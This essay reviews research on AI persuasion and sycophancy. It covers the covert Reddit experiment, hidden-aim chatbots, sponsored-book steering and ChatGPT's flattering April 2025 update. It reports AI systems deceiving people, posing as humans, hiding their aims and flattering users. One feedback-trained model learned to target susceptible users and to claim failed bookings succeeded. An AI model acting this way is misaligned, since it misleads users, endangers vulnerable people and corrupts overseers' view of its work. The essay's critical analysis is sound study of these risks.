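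These figures are not a reliable measure of persuasion. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. People who changed their minds may have been more likely to leave their posts up. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, and the deletions were spread evenly across the types of reply, the rate for personalised replies would fall from 18 to about 8 per cent. That is still above the human rate, though the human rate is also a poor comparison.

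The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but they did not assign any to human persuaders. The human rate is an average over all direct replies, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, with users who had earned at least 30 deltas, but those users chose which posts to answer and may have chosen harder ones.

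A delta can also mark a very small change. In a discussion that the researchers reproduce, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awarded one to a commenter for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored". A person can acknowledge such factors and keep the same opinion. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than people who haven't.

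The comparison between personalised and generic replies is more trustworthy because the type of reply was assigned at random. Profiling the posters added about 1 percentage point, far too little to distinguish from chance with so few posts. This is consistent with the evidence that personal data adds little to political persuasion.

The accounts may have been more successful at hiding. The researchers report that in four months no user publicly voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments, although some may have had doubts and said nothing. Posing as a human does not necessarily make a machine more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI saw little point in trying to convince it, so they argued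 back less and changed their minds more. But posing as people let the Reddit accounts offer personal testimony, which an acknowledged chatbot can't do.

### The ethical objections

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected that they had not consented, that the forum banned undisclosed bots, and that the software had profiled them and faked traumatic experiences. Some also asked how the researchers knew their subjects were not bots. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

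The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers argued that laboratory experiments cannot capture how people change their minds in real life, and said that one of them had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful content. That review would not have addressed the main objection, which is that a reader who gives weight to a survivor's invented testimony has judged an argument by false evidence, whether or not she changes her mind. Google DeepMind's researchers would describe this as a harm in the process of persuasion.

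### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

The Reddit accounts hid that they were machines. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would only need to hide its aim, because users would already know they were talking to a machine. Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion with 3,160 participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against the user's existing view of a particular economic policy whenever it came up naturally. A control group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did the same, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

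One open conversation moved attitudes more than ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations). These shifts were equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

If the three groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference between any two would be around 0.04 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's earlier opinions. A shift of 0.034 would then be hard to distinguish from zero but easy to distinguish from 0.36.

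As with a broadcast, the hidden persuasion's average effect depends on both how many people received the message and how far it moved them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also separates these two steps. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails could easily go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9 per cent of users (0.034/0.36) had received any. If the topic came up for half of the users, the effect on them was about 0.07, a fifth of that of the open conversation. If it came up for everyone, they were highly resistant. The average fits all of these cases, so we can't tell from it whether users resisted the hidden arguments or rarely received them.

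A low dose seems the more likely explanation. *Just the facts* found that telling people beforehand about an attempt to persuade them made no detectable difference, so an open conversation does not seem to work because people know its purpose. A hidden persuader also has to hold back even when the topic comes up, because a user who asked how a tax works and got 25 arguments against it would soon notice. Since the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, its effect probably also had less time to fade.

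Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. If he is right, the low dose of persuasion in his experiment reflects a limit that a real propagandist would also face, rather than a flaw in the experiment. It still matters for the future whether users received little persuasion or resisted it, because resistance would be much harder to overcome. A propagandist could raise the dose by having the chatbot bring up the policy itself, at a greater risk of discovery, or by waiting for an election or crisis, when many people would ask about it.

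The experiment covered one economic policy, and other subjects could give different results. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing opposite sides pushed people's views much further apart on a little-known ballot measure than on the choice between Trump and Harris. People also bring up some subjects far more often, such as when they ask chatbots for advice about symptoms, money and things to buy. A chatbot can then try to persuade them without waiting for the subject to come up.

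### Sponsored e-books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied such a case at Princeton. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

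| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

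The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was trying to persuade. With the neutral chatbot, 73.2 per cent of people chose a book that nobody had sponsored. The chatbot told to persuade raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 points, which is 47 per cent of that 73.2 per cent. This proportion is called the persuasion rate, and it was 19 per cent for the chatbot that also hid its intent. Labels and a warning reduced the effect slightly, but the reduction could be due to chance.

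The models praised the sponsored books so consistently that praise could not explain why only some conversations led to a sale. The best predictors of a sale were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models rarely made things up, so a shopper who checked their claims would have found few lies. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the researchers can't be sure that the caveats and flat descriptions caused the sales.

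Concealing their purpose made the models about 60 per cent less persuasive, because they had to treat the other books more fairly. The two versions ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so the comparison was not fully random. If concealment reduced political persuasion by the same proportion, an open effect of 0.36 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.15. The topic would then have had to come up for just under a quarter of Kalla's users to produce the average effect he found. But political opinions may well resist hidden arguments more than choices between unfamiliar books do.

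After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. About a third kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between the five groups. Even after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by only about 5 points among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. A simpler reading is that participants didn't care much about the books, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People are easy to steer when they care so little about a choice, so the result may not carry over to choosing a car or a pension.

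But a company can profit from this without changing anyone's convictions. A shop assistant on commission also talks down the cheaper product, but customers expect that, whereas many people regard a chatbot as an impartial adviser. When the chatbot had been told to persuade, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to it noticed any bias.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model becomes more persuasive when it manipulates people more. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the participants thought they were helping to test a new investment or health service. Two-thirds of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as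 getting them to favour the riskier fund.

The researchers either told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, or just gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. For the conversations about policy, another language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other groups, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had been told to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it had not.

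One version made more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but this brought no detectable gain. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and about equal numbers of people agreed to sign a petition. Both versions did better than the one-sided information cards that the control group read. The similar results for the two versions fit the finding that lies added little to a chatbot's persuasive power, and they suggest that both versions persuaded people mainly through ordinary argument.

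The pattern was less clear for money and health. The manipulative instructions were better at strengthening people's existing preference for one of the funds, but no better at reversing it. With supplements, they reversed more preferences. The version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences, possibly because the cards, which claimed to show reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. Manipulative tactics sometimes help, but how often they are used is an unreliable guide to whether persuasion succeeds.

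In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their views or act. They were more likely to change their views where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. A model may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and the failure. The correlations therefore do not show that guilt backfires. The researchers also did not adjust them for the number of tactics they examined.

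A developer who counts a model's manipulative replies before releasing it learns how often it produces them, but little about how many people they will influence.

Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to act on policy and health, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. Most other experiments on AI persuasion have used British or American participants, so their results may be a poor guide to most of the world.

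### Swarms that fake agreement

A persuader can also hide how many people are speaking. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI accounts that coordinate with one another, join online communities and fabricate consensus. David Rand, a co-author, had found little evidence that microtargeting works, so the warning comes partly from someone who does not assume that new techniques succeed.

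Faked agreement can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a woman reads ten complaints about a local clinic, and each is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the clinic is bad as if it is good. Ten independent complaints should multiply her odds that the clinic is bad by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one program wrote all ten, they count as no more than a single complaint and should multiply her odds by 1.5 at most. Her reasoning is sound, but she has counted one source as ten. Checking the facts in each post would not reveal that they all came from the same source.

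So far, researchers have observed only parts of such a swarm. The Reddit experiment showed that dozens of AI accounts could take part in a community for months without causing public alarm. But its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared in the same discussion and did not fake agreement. A researcher also reviewed each comment, whereas the swarms in the warning would run on their own. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of real covert campaigns that used language models to generate comments and fake personas, some of which failed to attract attention.

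The threat to democracy is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the eventual impact of swarms "is not predetermined". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and, like Linch, points to the lack of visible effects outside the laboratory, even though every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology.

This argument is strong against openly persuasive chatbots but weaker against hidden ones. The public learned about the Reddit accounts because the researchers confessed to the moderators. A hostile government would not have done so, and the forum might still not know. The lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that nobody is running such accounts. It is somewhat better evidence that they have not had enormous effects, but only if someone could trace a change in opinion to its cause.

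### Planted news, paid endorsement and troll farms

People hid the source of persuasion long before computers. In 1929 Edward Bernays, who defended propaganda, arranged for young women to smoke in New York's Easter parade. Newspapers covered it as a gesture for women's equality, without knowing that he worked for a tobacco company. In 1983 Soviet intelligence planted an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper, claiming that the American military had created AIDS. Soviet media later cited the newspaper as an independent source.

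These operations relied on the same deception as a swarm or a sponsored chatbot, because the audience thought the speaker had no stake in the matter. But a planted letter could not answer readers who doubted it, and Bernays could not change the parade for each spectator. A chatbot that recommends books can answer doubts and adapt its pitch to each shopper. In the Princeton experiment, paid placement on a search page barely raised sales of sponsored books above chance, while a chatbot that talked to each shopper nearly tripled them. The search page is a weak stand-in for older advertising, though, because it gave sponsored books a better position but did not endorse them.

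Human troll farms come closest to swarms. Before the 2016 US election, employees of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed as Americans on social media, argued with strangers and even organised real rallies. They could adapt to replies, as a chatbot does. Yet in a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's Twitter accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. Most of the exposure was among a small group of strongly Republican users, who needed little persuading.

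Language models would not by themselves give such an operation a more persuadable audience, but they would make it much cheaper and easier to keep secret. The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees, some of whom talked to journalists, while a swarm might need only a few operators. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour a product or a policy, the instructions would be a written record, but Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit a system without access to its instructions and logs.

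## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

A chatbot can also distort people's judgement when nobody has told it to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. Sycophancy mostly strengthens opinions that people already hold. The persuasion rate covers only people who did not already agree, so it would miss most of this effect.

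### Four days in April

OpenAI started releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

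By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and it attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

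The second account, three days later, was more specific. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, users' earlier conversations and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One change added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after a reply.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests the company required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, the users seemed to like it. The company trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

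The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the training. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both the training and the test. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when its test scores are good.

### How approval trains a model to flatter

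A newly trained language model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Companies improve it partly through reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps.

1. The model writes replies to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each reply, for example for accuracy, safety and whether users like it.
3. The system combines the scores, giving each signal a weight.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

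Suppose that a man asks whether he should put his savings into a café. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality, and half of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores only 0.5 for quality, but 90 per cent of users would give it a thumbs-up. If quality has a weight of 1 and users' approval a weight of 0.5, the totals are:

candid = 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05

flattering = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

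If the company raises the weight on approval to 1, the candid reply scores 1.30 and the flattering reply scores 1.40. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Repeated rounds of training can make flattery common even if flattering replies have only a small advantage in each round. Suppose 1 reply in 20 flatters the user at first, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 19. If each round doubles those odds, they reach 32 to 19 after five rounds, and about 63 per cent of replies are flattering.

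The man clicks thumbs-up long before he knows whether the café will make money, so the training data doesn't include his later regret. OpenAI said it would correct this by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making its users easier to please, as recommender systems did with simulated users.

### Training on simulated users

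Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how far this process could go. The researchers began with a small version of Llama that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

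In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and users tended to give a thumbs-down to replies that admitted this. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

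Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible. The descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This raised its ratings overall, because it kept its good ratings from the 98 per cent and gained better ones from the 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even when it was not told that the susceptible users were gullible.

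Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, probably because nothing in the tests marked the user as susceptible. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

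The researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad advice. The April update supports the general mechanism, since feedback from real people probably helped make GPT-4o more agreeable. But nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model had learned to single out susceptible people.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Fortune (2026) describes one about litter left in a park without bins. Reddit users favoured the reply that the park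 expects visitors to take their rubbish home.

The models affirmed what the user had done "49% more often" than people did. According to a summary by Stanford (2026), this figure covers both the general requests and the Reddit posts. It seems to mean percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the general requests, people affirmed the conduct 39 per cent of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87 per cent. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed it 51 per cent of the time. The human rate there was zero because of how the researchers had chosen the posts, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them.

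These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. On the general requests, a typical model took a side in only about 885 of 3,027 cases, so the 87 per cent figure describes fewer than a third of its answers. The Reddit result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly, because a model that answered at random would affirm half of the posts. The general requests are better evidence of a tendency to agree. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, again counting only replies that took a side.

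### Effects on certainty, apologies and trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves as more in the right than those whose chatbot had not, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100). The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism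 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain some of this. A friendlier tone didn't change how people judged themselves. Telling them that a human had written the reply didn't either, although they trusted the writer more when told this.

Participants rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted their source more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". So people may not recognise flattery when it is presented as a considered judgement, and the next model trained on their ratings will then learn to flatter.

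Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with participants to one that criticized them. They didn't include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The 17-point difference therefore combines the effects of agreement and criticism, just as the gaps in the election experiments combined the effects of opposing chatbots. The researchers asked about intentions right after one conversation, so we don't know whether anyone's friendship or marriage suffered.

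Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer the flattering models. The April episode is partial evidence against this, since users complained and the company withdrew the update within days. But that flattery was easy to see, and a model that quietly takes the user's side in a quarrel would annoy far fewer people.

### Delusions and lawsuits

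A June 2025 *New York Times* article, "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Since then, many users and families have sued OpenAI, saying that long conversations with ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged self-harm. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.

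Eight American states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In its own accounts of the April update, OpenAI describes a mistake instead, but these accounts also show that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

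The conversations in such cases can be evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when, but not of what would have happened without it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and says the chatbot deepened his delusions. Mania can make people talk for hours, so a long and increasingly strange conversation may be a symptom of the illness, a reason it got worse, or both.

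One lawsuit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old programmer with severe epilepsy, who died in February 2026. She felt her medicine slowed her speech and thinking, and she needed to find a job within weeks to stay in the United States. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* (in Russian), ChatGPT drew up schedules for reducing her dose to zero and approved of her hiding this from her doctor. When she asked whether to resume the medicine, it told her to hold out. The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

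The possible causal link is clearer here than in most of the delusion cases, because stopping such medicines abruptly can increase the risk of seizures. But Wan had raised the idea herself, and she might have stopped taking the medicine even if the chatbot had objected. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Wan was using GPT-4o nine months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so restoring the earlier version did not make the model safe. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

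OpenAI has denied responsibility in other cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports the company's reply that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. In December 2026, whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible was still unresolved in a San Francisco court where families were suing, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A verdict would settle who is liable in a particular case, but not how often chatbots make people ill.

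### Users who show signs of crisis

The only large-scale figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same share may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first figure would be about 560,000 people and each of the others 1.2 million.

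Detecting something so rare is difficult. Suppose that 100 users in a million are psychotic or manic. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others would flag about 690 people, or 0.07 per cent of users. About 600 of those people would not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some false positives. The system can also miss people who are ill but never mention their symptoms.

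Even perfect figures on users in crisis would not show how many of those crises ChatGPT had caused. Many of its hundreds of millions of users are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons, and some of them may have turned to the chatbot for help and received it. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions, or none. OpenAI already does something close to this in its A/B tests. It could measure the difference by randomly assigning people a more or less agreeable version and tracking their mental health, though it could not ethically give people a version it believed to be dangerous.

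### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic, although the tests differ too much to rank the models. The Insider reports that in April 2026 researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions. Claude and GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised users to seek help.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to a passage from the company that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. On these two subjects, the user is often the only source of information and there is no agreed answer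 to check.

OpenAI's tests also suggest that training can reduce the problem. Clinicians reviewed replies to difficult conversations about mental health and found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from an October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automatic test, 92 per cent of that GPT-5 version's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27 per cent for the version from two months earlier. The test used unusually hard cases, so the older version failed less often in ordinary use.

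Most of these figures come from companies judging their own products. They all date from May 2026 or earlier, so they do not cover later models.

### Private agreement and memory

Flattery and its main danger are both old. An adviser's approval is useful only if the adviser sometimes withholds it. Suppose a friend approves of 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. If a plan has an even chance of being good, her approval raises that chance to 75 per cent. A chatbot that approves of 95 per cent of good plans and 85 per cent of bad ones raises it only to 53 per cent. Someone who trusts the chatbot's approval as much as the friend's will trust it far too much.

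A human flatterer usually wants something, and other people can often see what it is. He also has limited time and may flatter a rival the next day. A chatbot is available at any hour and does not tire of a subject. Its users know it has nothing personal to gain, which may be why so many of them mistake its agreement for impartiality.

Partisan media also tell people what they like to hear, but they address a whole audience. A Fox viewer who suspects his brother of cheating him over a will won't hear the channel take his side. Members of a like-minded group can respond to personal troubles, but any of them may disagree, and a relative may notice what the group is doing. When a chatbot agrees with someone in private, nobody else is there to object.

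Memory makes the agreement more personal. Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations, so they can draw on a user's fears, quarrels and ambitions the next time he writes. This is a form of monitoring, although the user supplies the information himself and often finds it convenient. The stored facts may include things he has told nobody else, whereas a record of Facebook Likes contains only hints about his personality.

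Personal data added little when chatbots argued for a fixed political position, but it could matter more for sycophancy. A chatbot mainly needs good arguments to change a stranger's mind about housing, but it has to know what he thinks to agree with him, and its memory contains that information. The user may also mistake his own view, repeated back to him, for a second opinion. If he mentions in March that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot refers to the plot in May, he hears his own suspicion repeated as an established fact.

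There is still little evidence on how chatbot memory affects sycophancy. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Williams and colleagues, who did not test a chatbot with memory, warn of "hyper-personalized echo chambers" and suggest that users could train a model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile.

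A record of past conversations could also protect people. According to the *New York Times*, which read Wan's conversations, she told ChatGPT at least 158 times that she was anxious about coming off her medicine. A system designed to look for such patterns could have treated the repetition as a warning.

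## Chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the political experiments, researchers paid people to talk to chatbots. During the campaign for the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, millions of Americans talked to chatbots without being paid. Some answered text messages from campaigns and found themselves talking to a chatbot. Many more asked general assistants such as ChatGPT their own questions.

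### Campaigns' texting agents

A texting agent is a language model that a campaign gives approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. Customers of Convos, a firm that sells these agents, supply candidates' biographies, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the agent takes over when the voter replies, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

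CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the agents also record what voters care about and that the firms keep the transcripts. Convos tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026). A good canvasser takes similar notes but can't visit thousands of people in a day.

Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a chatbot. California and North Dakota require them to do so in the first message. Convos encourages its customers to disclose it, and its co-founder Andrew Missey says some people talk longer when they know. Campaigns may also gain little by hiding the chatbot. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

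AI's advantage over champion debaters depended on long replies, and texting removes much of that advantage. Convos tells its agents to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, because voters ignore long political texts. The agents still answer within 30 seconds, in any language, and never get tired.

### How many votes the texts could have won

One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, a similar response rate, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but nobody knows how many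 of the 10,000 would have voted for her anyway.

If one in 25 of the people in the firm's 35,000 conversations had switched to the candidate who paid for the texts, the texts would have won only about 1,400 votes. That rate is an upper-end assumption, about twice the largest change in voting intentions in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. If a third of the effect lasted a month, which is also an upper-end assumption, conversations held in early October would have won about 470 votes.

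The real number could easily be lower. Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to complete a conversation, while a voter can stop replying after one text. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which also sells texting agents, says that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, only 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients exchange that many, and some of them presumably support the candidate already. A few hundred changed votes can decide a close House race, but only if those voters all live in that district.

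### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They based the estimate on an experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

They then estimated the cost of reaching people outside an experiment. For the video, they used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements, which political consultants put at about 50 dollars per 1,000 views. For the chatbot, they considered three ways to recruit people. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, ran others that offered a dollar for chatting, and calculated the price of hiring survey workers.

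People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its experimental effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the lowest, which Chen and colleagues used, was 1 per cent. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in this way. The second row of the table shows their estimate with the median answer instead.

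| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, people invited through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, people offered $1 through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
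| Chatbot, hired survey workers | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot therefore comes out ahead only under the most pessimistic view of advertising and the most optimistic view of chatbots. With the median answer, advertisements are about seven to ten times cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because survey workers seemed more willing to engage in their conversations than people who came through Meta. Newer models could shift the comparison in chatbots' favor. In Chen, Kalla and Le's later experiment, chatbots did beat a campaign video.

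The estimates also show how many votes each method could win. Hiring every American on the survey platform, about 110,000 people, would win only 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation, and the campaign would gain 57,000 votes. That is roughly one vote for every 2,300 people who see the advertisement. Even on the pessimistic assumption, the YouTube video wins one vote for every 2,000 viewers.

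### The exposure argument and the reply to it

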